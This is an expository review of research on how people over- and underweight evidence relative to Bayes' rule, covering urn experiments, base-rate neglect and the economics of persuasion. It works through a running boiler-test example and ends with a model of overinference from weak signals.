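# Overinference and underweighting of evidence: how errors in belief updating change persuasion and manipulation

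## What counts as drawing too much or too little from evidence?

People often revise their beliefs by the wrong amount when they get new evidence. Nearly all researchers define the right amount using Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that specifies how a prior belief and a piece of evidence combine into a new belief. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began comparing people's answers with the rule in the 1960s, mostly by drawing poker chips from urns. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shifted attention in the 1970s to the mental shortcuts behind the errors, and the economist David Grether brought the subject into economics in 1980.

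Information design, a separate branch of economics, studies people who choose what evidence others see. Its founding models assume that the audience handles evidence perfectly. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), the standard review of the errors people make with evidence, still described research on persuasion as "virtually untouched" by what psychologists had learned about those errors. Economists have since begun to combine the two lines of research, which requires defining a few terms more precisely than everyday language does.

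### Bayes' rule in odds

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that her boiler has a hidden crack. A firm that sells boilers offers her a free test that gives the right reading 80% of the time, whether or not the boiler is cracked. Her test comes back positive. Among 1,000 homes like hers, 100 have a cracked boiler, and 80 of those test positive. The other 900 have a sound boiler, and 180 of those also test positive. So 80 of the 260 positive tests come from cracked boilers, and by Bayes' rule her belief should rise to 31%.

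The same sum is shorter in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her prior odds are 1 to 9. The reading is a signal, meaning a piece of evidence whose probability depends on which state of the world is true, and what matters about it is the likelihood ratio: the probability of a positive reading if the boiler is cracked (80%) over its probability if the boiler is sound (20%), which is 4. Bayes' rule then reads

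posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31% again. This is her Bayesian posterior.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log of her prior odds is −2.20, the log of the likelihood ratio is 1.39, and the sum, −0.81, is the log odds of 31%. The log of the likelihood ratio is how far the signal should move her log odds. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, define a signal's strength as the absolute value of this number and treat direction separately, which is convenient because people seldom get the direction wrong. Strength rises slowly at first and then faster as accuracy improves. A test that is right 51% of the time has a strength of 0.04, compared with 0.41 at 60% and 2.94 at 95%. The log likelihood ratios of independent signals add up, so a second positive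 reading from an independent test of the same quality would bring the homeowner to 64%.

Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs a person might hold after seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior, and this matters when somebody else chooses the evidence. Before the test, the homeowner can work out that a positive reading has a 26% chance of coming up and would raise her belief that the boiler is cracked to 31%, while a negative reading has a 74% chance and would lower it to 2.7%. Weighted by those chances, the two posteriors average exactly 10%, her prior. If she expected the test to leave her more worried on average, she would already have grounds to be more worried. Economists call this requirement Bayes plausibility, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* treats it as the only constraint that Bayes' rule puts on a persuader. The firm could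 swap its test for one that never misses a crack but raises a false alarm in 40% of sound boilers. Positive readings would then come up 46% of the time, but each would raise her belief only to 22%. The firm can make positive readings more frequent by making each one less convincing, but it cannot raise the average belief of someone who updates correctly.

### Two ways to describe a departure

Grether's rule keeps the shape of Bayes' rule and adds two exponents:

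posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

In log form, α multiplies the prior and β multiplies the signal. Bayes' rule is the case where both equal 1. A person underinfers when β is below 1, treating signals as weaker than they are, and overinfers when β is above 1, treating them as stronger. When α is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect. Benjamin finds that the opposite error, an α above 1, is so rare in experiments that it has no accepted name.

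When the prior is 50%, its log odds are zero and α drops out, so experimenters who want to isolate β start their subjects at even chances. In an example from Edwards, one urn holds 70% red chips and another holds 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. The chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people guess something like 70% or 80%, which corresponds to a β between 0.25 and 0.41. These values describe people's answers but do not show what causes them. Benjamin says explicitly that he does not regard the two exponents as fixed traits of a person, and much of the experimental work is about how they change from one problem to the next.

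Under linear underreaction, the person's updated belief is a weighted average of the prior, with weight χ, and the Bayesian posterior, with weight 1 − χ. If χ is 0.3, the homeowner's updated belief is about 25% instead of the Bayesian 31%. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, call this conservative Bayesianism and trace it to Edwards. The word "conservatism" is ambiguous in this literature, since other writers use it for underinference in general and Benjamin uses it only for one theory of underinference.

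The two rules can predict similar beliefs on a single question and still differ in ways a persuader could use. Suppose the test is worthless, right half the time. Under linear underreaction the homeowner stays at 10%, as she should. Under Grether's rule with α = 0.5 she moves to 25% on no evidence, because she underweights her prior whenever she updates. Now suppose an engineer opens the boiler and shows her the crack. Under Grether's rule she becomes certain for any β above zero. Under linear underreaction with χ = 0.3 she stops at 73%, which is hard to believe of someone looking at a crack. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) has to treat the two rules under separate assumptions for these reasons.

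Papers in this field use the same letters for different quantities. The table shows the usage kept from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value under Bayes' rule | Letter in other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | weight on the prior odds in Grether's rule | 1 | d in Benjamin |
| β | weight on the likelihood ratio in Grether's rule | 1 | c in Benjamin |
| χ | share of the prior in linear underreaction | 0 | 1 − λ in Kobayashi |
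| γ | how steeply perceived signal strength rises with true strength | 1 | β in Augenblick and colleagues |

### Inference and reaction

If the homeowner has α = 0.5 and β = 0.7, she underweights both her prior and the test. Her prior odds of 1/9 become 1/3, the likelihood ratio of 4 becomes 2.64, and their product is odds of 0.88, or a belief of 47%. Bayes' rule gives 31%. Her belief moves too far, even though she infers too little from the test, because she underweights her prior.

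The two errors push her belief in opposite directions. Underinference alone would have left her at 23%, and base-rate neglect alone would have left her at 57%. Overinference and underinference therefore describe how strong she takes a signal to be, while overreaction and underreaction describe where her belief ends up. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) defines overreaction and underreaction by the position of beliefs, regardless of cause. A person overreacts to a signal if the Bayesian posterior lies between her prior and her new belief, and underreacts if her new belief lies between her prior and the Bayesian posterior. Augenblick and colleagues mostly use "overinfer" and "overreact" interchangeably, and distinguish them only where something like base-rate neglect could make them differ.

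Benjamin points out that someone who discounts the prior and the evidence equally can still reach the wrong answer, because equal discounts pull every belief towards 50%. If α and β are both 0.5, the homeowner arrives at 40%, which is still too high.

Base-rate neglect does not always produce overreaction either, though summaries often say it does. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, write that base-rate neglect leads to too much updating and conservatism to too little, and that the stronger of the two sets the direction. That holds under the condition Benjamin attaches, that the prior is lopsided and the signal points against it. When the signal agrees with the prior, base-rate neglect has the opposite effect. Suppose the homeowner's reading comes up negative, which is evidence that the boiler is sound. Bayes' rule takes her from 10% down to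 2.7%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.7 she instead goes up to 11%, because underweighting her low prior raises her estimate by more than the test result lowers it. That is neither overreaction nor underreaction on the definitions above. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, call it a wrong-direction reaction and find it in their experiments after signals that confirm what people already expected.

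So "she overreacts" is shorthand for how a person with a given prior responds to a given signal. The homeowner's beliefs also need not average to her prior of 10%. Across positive and negative readings, they average about 20%. Under linear underreaction the average would stay at 10%, because she would be mixing her prior with Bayesian posteriors that already average to it.

### Being moved and being harmed

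The boiler firm is a sender, the party who chooses what evidence to produce or show. The homeowner is the receiver, who updates on it and acts. In the basic model, as de Clippel and Zhang set it out, the two share a prior, neither knows the true state, the sender picks the probabilities with which each result will appear in each state, and the receiver sees the result and chooses the action that looks best to her. They assume that the sender himself updates correctly, on the ground that someone who works at persuasion will take the trouble to get the odds right. (They use "signal" for the whole scheme of probabilities. Here that scheme is an experiment, and a signal is one result of it.)

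The model also assumes commitment, meaning that the sender fixes how the evidence will be produced before anyone sees the result, and the receiver knows the method. The firm states its test's true error rates, runs the test once and shows her the result. It cannot repeat the test until it gets a positive reading, or hide a negative one. Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, calls this power questionable in many applications, and real sales visits support this view. But the assumption is useful because it rules out lying and concealment, so any remaining harm must come from how the receiver handles honest evidence.

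Little (2023) uses "persuasion" for any attempt by a sender to make a receiver's beliefs or behaviour "more favorable", whether the receiver gains or loses. This includes a doctor who chooses tests to talk a reluctant patient into a necessary operation. From here on, "manipulation" means persuasion that leaves the receiver worse off, judged by correct probabilities, than no persuasion would have. This definition does not require deceit or an intent to harm.

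Suppose a cracked boiler will cause £1,000 of damage unless the homeowner replaces it for £400. Replacing it makes sense only if the chance of a crack exceeds 40%. Without the test, she puts that chance at 10% and keeps her boiler. A positive reading raises her estimate to 47%, so she buys a new one. Out of 1,000 homeowners like her, 80 replace a cracked boiler and gain £600 each, while 180 replace a sound one and waste £400 each. On average, the 1,000 homeowners are £24 worse off than if they had never met the firm. A Bayesian would have raised her estimate only to 31% and kept her boiler. The firm manipulated these homeowners even though every fact it gave them was true.

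If the price is cut to £250, replacing makes sense above 25%. The homeowner is just as wrong about the odds and buys on the same readings, so the firm sells as many boilers, but those 1,000 homeowners now gain £15 a head. The evidence still moves her belief too far, but she is better off for it because the correct belief is also above 25%.

The neighbour who mixes in her prior with χ = 0.3 reaches only 24.5% after a positive reading, so at £250 she keeps her boiler. She misses the £15 a Bayesian would have gained, but nobody has manipulated her, because she ends up exactly where she would have been without the test. Harm here is measured against what would have happened without persuasion. Comparing a receiver with a perfect reasoner instead shows losses even where there is no manipulation.

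Both comparisons use true frequencies and average over all the readings that might have come up. One owner who replaces a sound boiler has had bad luck, but that doesn't show that the policy was bad. The receiver's own opinion isn't a reliable way to judge the bargain, because the belief that led her to buy also makes the purchase look good to her.

### Why Bayes' rule, and what a departure from it shows

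The count of 1,000 homes is already most of the case for using Bayes' rule as the yardstick. The rule follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, and anyone who wants her beliefs to match frequencies will end up using it. A second argument, from betting, does not rely on long runs. Suppose that before the test the homeowner prices bets by the correct probabilities. A bookmaker buys from her, for 31p, a ticket that pays £1 if the boiler is cracked, and they agree that the sale is void if the reading is negative. The reading is positive, her belief jumps to 47%, and he sells the ticket back to her for 47p. He has made 16p without risk, and by placing a small side bet on a negative reading he can spread the gain so that he makes about 4p whatever the result. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer point out that the argument gives the bookmaker a lot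 of power, since he trades both before and after the news, sees the news himself and knows her mistake.

According to the argument, a person errs when her beliefs don't match her own view of the evidence. An experimenter sees a mismatch between her beliefs and the *experimenter's* view of the evidence, and either mismatch can occur without the other. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models a person who hears how a signal is generated, puts some trust in that account and the rest in an alternative, and then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

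Suppose the homeowner in the boiler case is 75% confident in the firm's description of the test and gives the remaining 25% to the possibility that the reading is no better than a coin toss. She will treat the test as 72.5% accurate, which makes the likelihood ratio 2.64, the same value that β = 0.7 produced. If she also believes that a quarter of boilers like hers are cracked, instead of a tenth, her answer will be 47%. We can't tell from that one answer whether she is mishandling both the prior and the evidence or is a perfect Bayesian who doubts the numbers she was given. If she is the Bayesian and her doubts are sound, she is making no mistake.

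Noor and Yang point out that under Bayes' rule, Grether's rule and linear underreaction, making a signal rarer in every state by the same factor should not change the resulting belief, because the likelihood ratio stays the same. But rarity matters to someone who doubts that the signal is genuine. Their example is a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts all the time, the message is probably genuine. If the sibling nearly always phones, a scammer is the better explanation, even though a genuine request may be just as diagnostic of need in both cases. They cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which subjects updated less on average when the signal they saw was rarer, with the prior and the likelihood ratio held fixed. This result is hard to explain with α, β or χ alone.

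The defence of the subject has limits, however. An old version, which Benjamin credits to Winkler and Murphy, holds that each piece of evidence outside the laboratory tends to partly repeat the last, so people sensibly learn to discount it and then do the same in urn experiments, where every draw is independent. Benjamin replies that nobody has established what everyday random processes look like, and that other scholars excuse a different error by assuming the reverse pattern. He also cites participants' answers to two questions about a fair coin. Asked how many heads would come up in ten tosses, they gave roughly correct answers, which make nine heads about ten times as likely as ten. Asked about the next toss after nine heads in a row, they put heads at roughly half the chance of tails, which makes nine heads at least twenty times as likely as ten. No single model of the coin fits both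 answers, so these participants cannot be defended as good Bayesians who had the wrong model.

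## Do people usually draw too little from evidence, or too much?

Psychologists concluded from experiments with poker chips in the 1960s that people change their minds too little, but in the 1970s many of them concluded from experiments with short character sketches that people infer too much from evidence. Later work mostly supports both sets of results, which are compatible because the experiments measured different mistakes. People tend to give too little weight both to new evidence and to their priors.

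### Conservatism

Subjects in the poker-chip experiments know the mix of colours in each urn, so they have everything they need to apply Bayes' rule, and the experimenter can compare each answer with the correct one. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three such experiments. Subjects usually moved less from the prior than Bayes' rule prescribes, and this "conservatism" decreased as each chip became less informative.

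Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, used a task closer to a real job. Subjects watched dots appear in the twelve sectors of a simulated radar screen and judged which of four possible processes was producing them. Displays showed how likely each process was to put a dot in each sector. Subjects' beliefs were close to correct after one dot but fell behind what the evidence justified as more dots appeared.

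Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, concluded that opinions change in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but by too little. He blamed the difficulty of combining pieces of information. A rival theory held that people combine information well enough but misjudge how likely each sample was. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards tested that theory in 1968 by asking 24 undergraduates to write down how often each possible sample would come up. The students expected samples of five or eight chips to vary more than they do. Someone who applied Bayes' rule to those mistaken expectations would have underinferred by almost exactly as much as the students did.

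But the rival theory doesn't easily explain why people also underinfer from a single chip, since it is hard to believe that anyone misjudges how often one draw from a 70% red urn comes up red. Edwards's theory explains this better, because people must combine even one chip with a prior.

### Base rates

Amos Tversky, whom Edwards had mentored, gave a guest lecture on conservatism in Daniel Kahneman's graduate course in Jerusalem in 1968–69. Kahneman did not believe it, because he kept seeing people jump to conclusions on very little data. The two met for lunch to compare hunches and went on to collaborate.

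Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called the representativeness heuristic. A sample seems likely to have come from a source if it looks like that source. They tested the idea on about 1,500 Israeli high-school students. Because a sample's size does not affect how much it resembles its source, they predicted that the students would ignore sample size.

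In one set of problems, two-thirds of the cards in one deck carried a certain mark, compared with one-third in the other deck. Different students saw samples of different sizes with the same proportion of marked cards. With four marked cards out of six, the correct probability that the cards came from the first deck is 80%, and the median answer was 68%. With eight out of twelve, the correct probability is 94%, and the median answer was 70%. With 40 out of 60, the correct probability is 99.9999%, and the median answer was still 70%.

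Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiment dealt with priors. Subjects read a sketch of Jack, a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. One group believed that the sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the first group's odds that Jack was an engineer should be 5.4 times the second group's, however strong or weak the sketch is as evidence. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, report that, averaged over Jack and four similar sketches, the first group put the chance of an engineer at 55% and the second at 50%, so the first group's odds were only 1.2 times the second's.

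Subjects knew how to use the proportions. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, report that people who received no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%. Others read that Dick was a married man of high ability and motivation who was well liked by his colleagues. This description gave no evidence of whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, but they answered 50% whichever pool he came from.

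Jack's result has held up well in replications, though in many of them people used the proportions a little instead of ignoring them. Dick's has held up less well, with some researchers finding the same neglect and others finding that people stuck to the prior. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argue in *Presentation and Content* that subjects must understand that someone really drew the sketches at random before they will see the task as revising a probability.

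A cleaner experiment by Troutman and Shanteau used beads instead of character sketches. After seeing two beads drawn from one of two boxes, subjects gave one box an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then drew a "sample" containing no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty sample came first, subjects stayed at 50%. So it seems that merely going through the process of updating can make people less confident in what they already believed.

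People also neglect base rates when a problem states both the base rate and the reliability of the evidence. In Kahneman and Tversky's Cab Problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a Green cab caused an accident. The correct probability that the cab was Green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates in 1980, 36% of them answered 80%, the most common answer, and only about a tenth came close to 41%. Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case, and a fact about the city's cabs seems less relevant than a statement about this one. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording so that Blue cabs caused 85% of the city's accidents, far more people took the figure into account.

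A person can neglect the base rate and still infer too little from the evidence, as the homeowner with the boiler test did. In an experiment with chips, where the prior is 50%, only her underinference would have shown. In 1983 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom wrote that research with chips had been "quietly abandoned", partly because base-rate neglect looked like the opposite of conservatism. But Tversky and Kahneman's own results contained both errors, and their 1973 paper notes that estimates in urn problems were far less extreme than the correct values.

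### Grether's test

Economists suspected that unpaid subjects might not try very hard on hypothetical questions. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, returned to urn experiments, drew the balls in front of his subjects, and paid some of them a bonus for accuracy. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A were of one kind, compared with half in urn B. The prior probability of urn A was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Subjects saw six draws and said which urn they thought the balls came from.

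The design put resemblance in conflict with Bayes' rule. Suppose four of the six balls drawn are of the first kind, so the sample matches urn A. The likelihood ratio favoring A is only 1.4. If A had a prior of one-third, its posterior is 41%, so the right answer is B, but a subject who judges by resemblance will say A.

Grether estimated from these choices how heavily subjects weighted the prior and the evidence. Inexperienced or unpaid subjects neglected base rates, as the psychologists had predicted, but the evidence for the others was less clear. When a sample exactly matched an urn, subjects favored that urn more than the prior and the evidence alone explained. Grether (1992), in *Testing bayes rule and the representativeness heuristic*, found much weaker signs of this effect, and subjects seemed to use different strategies in equivalent problems depending on what data they saw. When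 Benjamin pooled the available experiments, the estimated effect of an exact match was close to zero, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out an effect.

### The pooled estimates

Benjamin's meta-analysis covers 16 papers on what he calls symmetric problems, which have two possible states and a signal that is equally accurate in both. To estimate β, the weight on evidence in Grether's rule, he used the 147 problems with a 50% prior. He plotted the log odds that subjects reported against the correct log odds and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that subjects updated correctly on average. To estimate α, the weight on the prior, he estimated how far each sample would have moved people from an even prior, subtracted that from their answers, and compared the remainder with the prior odds.

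| Experiments | Weight on evidence (β) | Weight on prior (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample shown at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample shown at once, subjects paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Signals shown one after another, mostly recent economics experiments | 0.53 | 0.88 |

In Edwards's example of eight red chips and four blue, the correct answer is 97%. A weight on evidence (β) of 0.20 gives 66%, and a β of 0.38 gives 78%. Pay roughly doubled the weight on evidence, but the weight on the prior was lower in the paid experiments than in the whole set, so pay did not correct both errors.

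The figure of 0.20 exaggerates how little people infer from an ordinary piece of evidence. Problems with very strong evidence have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line, and people underinfer the most in those problems. In the 16 problems with a single signal, β averaged 0.70, and in the seven of those where subjects were paid, it averaged 0.86. These averages still indicate underinference, but much less of it.

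Benjamin nonetheless calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". He finds it in most of the problems he pooled and in most experiments that did not fit his criteria, including those with more than two kinds of signal. He says this surprised him, since discussions of small samples usually stress how much people read into them. By his account, people do overinfer from weak signals, which are nearly as likely under one state as the other, and sometimes from signals that confirm what they already believe.

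If a juror in the cab case used the average weights for paid subjects, 0.86 on a single signal and 0.43 on the prior, she would end up 61% sure that the cab was Green, when she should be 41% sure.

### Strength and weight

Every paper Benjamin found that varied only the size of a sample reported worse underinference from larger samples. In symmetric problems, inferences should depend on the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of signal, but people attend mostly to the proportion. In 1977 Evans and Dusoir asked undergraduates whether 8 heads and 2 tails were better evidence that a coin favours heads than 70 heads and 30 tails. More than two-thirds chose the larger proportion in comparisons like this one. The 100 flips are far better evidence, because they include 40 more heads than tails, compared with 6 more in the 10 flips.

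Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky built a general theory on this in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much credence it deserves. (Their "strength" differs from signal strength measured by the log likelihood ratio, which depends on both strength and weight.) In a run of coin tosses, the strength is how lopsided the result is and the weight is the number of tosses. In their theory, people form an impression from the strength and then adjust it too little for the weight.

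Griffin and Tversky gave undergraduates twelve problems with samples of between 3 and 33 signals. In a regression in logarithms, Bayes' rule implies a coefficient of 1 both for how lopsided a sample is and for its size. Griffin and Tversky reported 0.81 for lopsidedness and 0.31 for size. When Benjamin re-ran the regression on their published medians, he got 1.02 and 0.17, and he and Griffin could not work out why the figures differed. In both sets of estimates, and in Benjamin's pooled data (0.85 and 0.41), people respond much more to lopsidedness than to sample size.

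The theory also covers base rates, if the sketch of Jack is treated as the strength of the evidence and the mix of engineers and lawyers as its weight. Griffin and Tversky tested this by varying the prior while showing people samples of ten signals, each 60% accurate. With a prior of 90%, a sample split five and five carries no information and should leave people at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. A sample of six to four in favour of the likelier state should have raised them to 95%, but the median was 70%. The median rose above 90% only when eight or more signals favoured that state. Benjamin and colleagues call this the moderation effect, and they explore cases in which a persuader who likes what people already believe does better to keep quiet than to offer weak support for it.

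Griffin and Tversky suggested that their theory explained why scientists trust small studies too much while students in the chip experiments trust samples too little, since their own subjects overinferred from samples of three and five. Benjamin doubts this because the studies the scientists misjudged had between 15 and 100 participants, a range in which Griffin and Tversky's subjects underinferred. Other experiments have also rarely found overinference from three or five signals. When Antoniou and colleagues repeated Griffin and Tversky's study with fuller financial incentives and allowed for attitudes to risk, they found underinference at every sample size.

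### Forecasters, households and investors

Overreaction is much more common in evidence from outside the laboratory. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) tests whether professional forecasters' revisions to their predictions of inflation, growth and similar quantities predict their errors. A forecaster whose predictions tend to be too high after she raises them is making too much of the news. Individual forecasters typically made this error, but the average forecast moved too little. This can happen when each forecaster has some information that the others lack, because news that only a few of them have seen barely moves the average.

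Investors also seem to expect recent returns to continue. Greenwood and Shleifer, in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), compared six surveys that together ran from 1963 to 2011. Investors expected high returns from shares after prices had risen, when standard pricing models implied low returns.

Base-rate neglect is one possible cause of this pattern, even in someone who reads each new signal correctly. Suppose an investor expects shares to return 5% a year, and her experience deserves as much weight as nine years of data. If the market then returns 25%, a Bayesian would move a tenth of the way towards the new figure and expect 7%. With α at 0.6, she gives her experience only 0.6 of its proper weight, so it counts as 5.4 years of data and she expects 8.1%. If she discounts her past views again every year, her whole experience, including the latest return, eventually counts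 for only about two and a half years of data, however long she has been investing. Each new return then moves her expectation about two-fifths of the way towards it.

These surveys cannot settle how people weigh evidence, because nobody knows exactly what each forecaster or investor had seen, or how informative it was. Researchers can use an urn experiment to tell whether a person misreads a signal or neglects her prior, but they cannot tell this from a forecast error. Benjamin adds that most of the field evidence on errors in reasoning about probability comes from gambling, lotteries and sport, where the true odds are easier to establish.

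### News people want and news people expect

People may also treat the same evidence differently depending on whether they like it. Möbius and colleagues tested this with an IQ quiz. Subjects estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half, then revised their estimate after each of four signals that were 75% accurate. They gave good news a weight of 0.27 and bad news a weight of 0.17. When the same people judged a robot's score instead of their own, the gap disappeared, at least among subjects who had updated sensibly.

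Other experiments of this kind have not settled the question. Benjamin counts three papers that found stronger updating on good news, three that found stronger updating on bad news in at least some conditions, and five that found no difference. One of the first three found stronger updating on good news about people's looks but not about their intelligence. Differences in priors and in the accuracy of the signals do not seem to explain the mixed results.

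Psychologists and neuroscientists, who use a different method, almost always find that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In the experiment that became the model for later ones, Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as car theft or Parkinson's disease, then told them the average risk and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the average was lower than their first guess than when it was higher. But the news was good only for those who had started out pessimistic, and pessimists may differ from optimists in other ways, such as how sure they were of their first guess. Later experimenters avoided this problem by making up the averages at random, and they still found the asymmetry. Economists generally refuse to deceive subjects like this, which may be one reason the two literatures have not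 converged. Benjamin calls the evidence as a whole confusing.

Confirmatory bias is a tendency to read evidence as favouring what one already believes. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. After reading only a summary of a study, both groups moved towards its finding. After reading about its methods and criticisms of them, those who disliked the finding returned to their original view. By the end, both sides reported that their views had become more extreme.

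Critics point out that the effect does not always appear. When it does, it tends to appear in people's own reports of how much their opinions changed, not in comparisons of their opinions before and after. Benoît and Dubra have also shown that the opinions of perfect Bayesians can diverge in this way. Readers who have reason to think that studies favouring capital punishment come from biased researchers will discount those studies, and those readers were probably opponents already.

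Urn experiments leave less room for such explanations, and they give confirmatory bias moderate support. Pitz, Downing and Reinhold found in 1967 that people underinferred less from signals that agreed with their current belief. After a single contrary signal, many did not change their belief, or changed it in the wrong direction. Of three later experiments by economists, one, by Charness and Dave, found the bias, with people overinferring from confirming signals. The other two did not find it. Part of the effect may come from a reluctance to back down in public. Pitz found that it almost disappeared when subjects could no longer see their previous answer. However, another experiment found no difference between people who reported beliefs after every signal and people who reported only at the end.

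### How far to trust the experiments

Most of these results depend on people stating a probability, and there are good reasons to doubt that the stated number matches what they believe. DuCharme proposed in 1970 that people dislike giving answers close to certainty. In his experiments, answers matched Bayes' rule when the correct probability lay between about 27% and 73%, but were not extreme enough outside that range. An aversion to extreme answers could look like underinference when the evidence is strong, and like base-rate neglect when the prior is lopsided. The response scale also matters. Phillips and Edwards got less extreme answers when subjects reported probabilities, which stop at 0 and 100%, than when they reported odds.

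Benjamin accepts that people shading their final answers away from the extremes probably accounts for some of the error, but it can't account for all of it. If that were the only cause, people would give the same response to any two problems with the same correct answer. Griffin and Tversky's subjects saw samples in which 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 6 of 9, and 10 of 17 signals favoured one state. Each sample has a surplus of three signals, so the correct answer is always 77%, but the median answers became less extreme as the samples grew.

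Noise in reported beliefs can also bias the estimates. When signals arrive one at a time, economists usually treat a subject's last reported belief as her prior for the next signal. If she reported it carelessly, the regression will tend to understate the weight she gives it. Möbius and colleagues corrected for this by using the difficulty of each subject's quiz to predict her beliefs, and a second team used a similar method. Both got much the same estimates as before, but most other papers have not made the correction. Subjects also vary a great deal. In several experiments, between a third and a half of them did not change their answer after a signal. Coutts concluded that these people accounted for all the underinference in his data, but other researchers still found underinference after leaving such subjects out.

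Practice and feedback help less than one might hope. Donnell and DuCharme told subjects the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the subjects stopped underinferring, mostly within the first ten. But they then overinferred on a new kind of problem that beginners tend to get about right, because they had learned to give more extreme answers rather than to read evidence better.

The effect of using artificial urn problems is harder to assess, because making the task more realistic reduced errors in one experiment and increased them in another. Accounting students underinferred less when Eger and Dickhaut presented an urn problem as an accounting problem. But in an experimental market run by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser, base-rate neglect was stronger when people thought they were trading stocks than when they were betting on balls in urns.

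## Why does weak evidence move people too far and strong evidence not far enough?

Most of the urn experiments in which people underinferred used fairly strong evidence. Benjamin's survey lists about 500 treatments of symmetric problems from 21 papers, and Augenblick and colleagues found that none of these papers used a signal less than 60% accurate. People had underinferred less as Phillips and Edwards's chips became less informative, and studies with signals between 60% and 67% accurate had given mixed results. If that trend continued below 60%, people would overinfer once the evidence was weak enough.

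Much everyday news is weaker evidence than the signals in those studies. A new poll, a word of praise from a boss or a good day for share prices barely changes the odds of an election win, a promotion or a comfortable retirement. Augenblick and colleagues tested signals with accuracies as low as 50.5% and found that the trend continued. People treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong.

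### Knowing the direction but not the strength

Someone who reads that her candidate has gained in a poll knows that the candidate's chances have gone up, but not by how much. Augenblick and colleagues explain both errors with a model in which a person always gets a signal's direction right but estimates its strength only roughly. She knows that her estimate is rough, so she pulls it towards the strength she would expect from news of that kind. If she had no idea of the strength, she would treat every signal as typical, so she would overinfer from signals weaker than the typical one and underinfer from stronger ones. A person with some idea of the strength makes the same errors, but smaller ones.

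This pattern holds even if a person doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Augenblick and colleagues assume only that her estimates of a signal's strength are right on average, tend to be higher for stronger signals and are never perfect, and that she settles somewhere between her estimate and what she expected beforehand. They prove that, on average, she then judges exactly one strength correctly, overinfers from weaker signals and underinfers from stronger ones.

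To get a formula they could fit to data, they also assume that the logarithms of the true strengths, and of the errors in her estimates, follow bell curves. A person who handles her rough estimates correctly will then perceive, on average,

perceived strength = k × (true strength)^γ

The exponent γ is v / (v + σ²), where v is the variance of log strength across the signals she sees and σ² is the variance of the error in her log estimate. γ is 1 if she reads strength perfectly and 0 if her estimates are pure noise, in which case she treats all signals as equally strong. The multiplier k equals e^(γ²σ²/2) × m^(1−γ), where m is the strength she expects before she makes an estimate.

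The crossing point is the strength at which perceived and true strength are equal. Setting S = k × S^γ and dividing both sides by S^γ gives S^(1−γ) = k, so

S* = k^(1/(1−γ))

Augenblick and colleagues estimate a k of 0.88 and a γ of 0.76 from their first experiment. The crossing point is therefore 0.88 to the power 4.17, or 0.59. This is a log likelihood ratio in natural logarithms, equivalent to odds of 1.8 to 1 and an accuracy of 64%. The value of k depends on the units, because k is the perceived strength of a signal whose true strength is 1, which in natural logarithms means a signal that is 73% accurate. In base-10 logarithms, the same behaviour would give a k of 0.72, but γ and the 64% would stay the same. A k below 1 therefore does not mean that people underinfer in general.

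The table applies the formula to signals of different accuracy. For someone who starts at 50%, the correct belief equals the signal's accuracy. The last column gives the belief they would reach based on the signal's perceived strength.

| Accuracy | True strength | Perceived strength | Perceived ÷ true | Belief from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 51.9% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 56.5% |
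| 60% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 60.9% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 64.1% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.8 | 75.5% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 | 0.7 | 88.1% |

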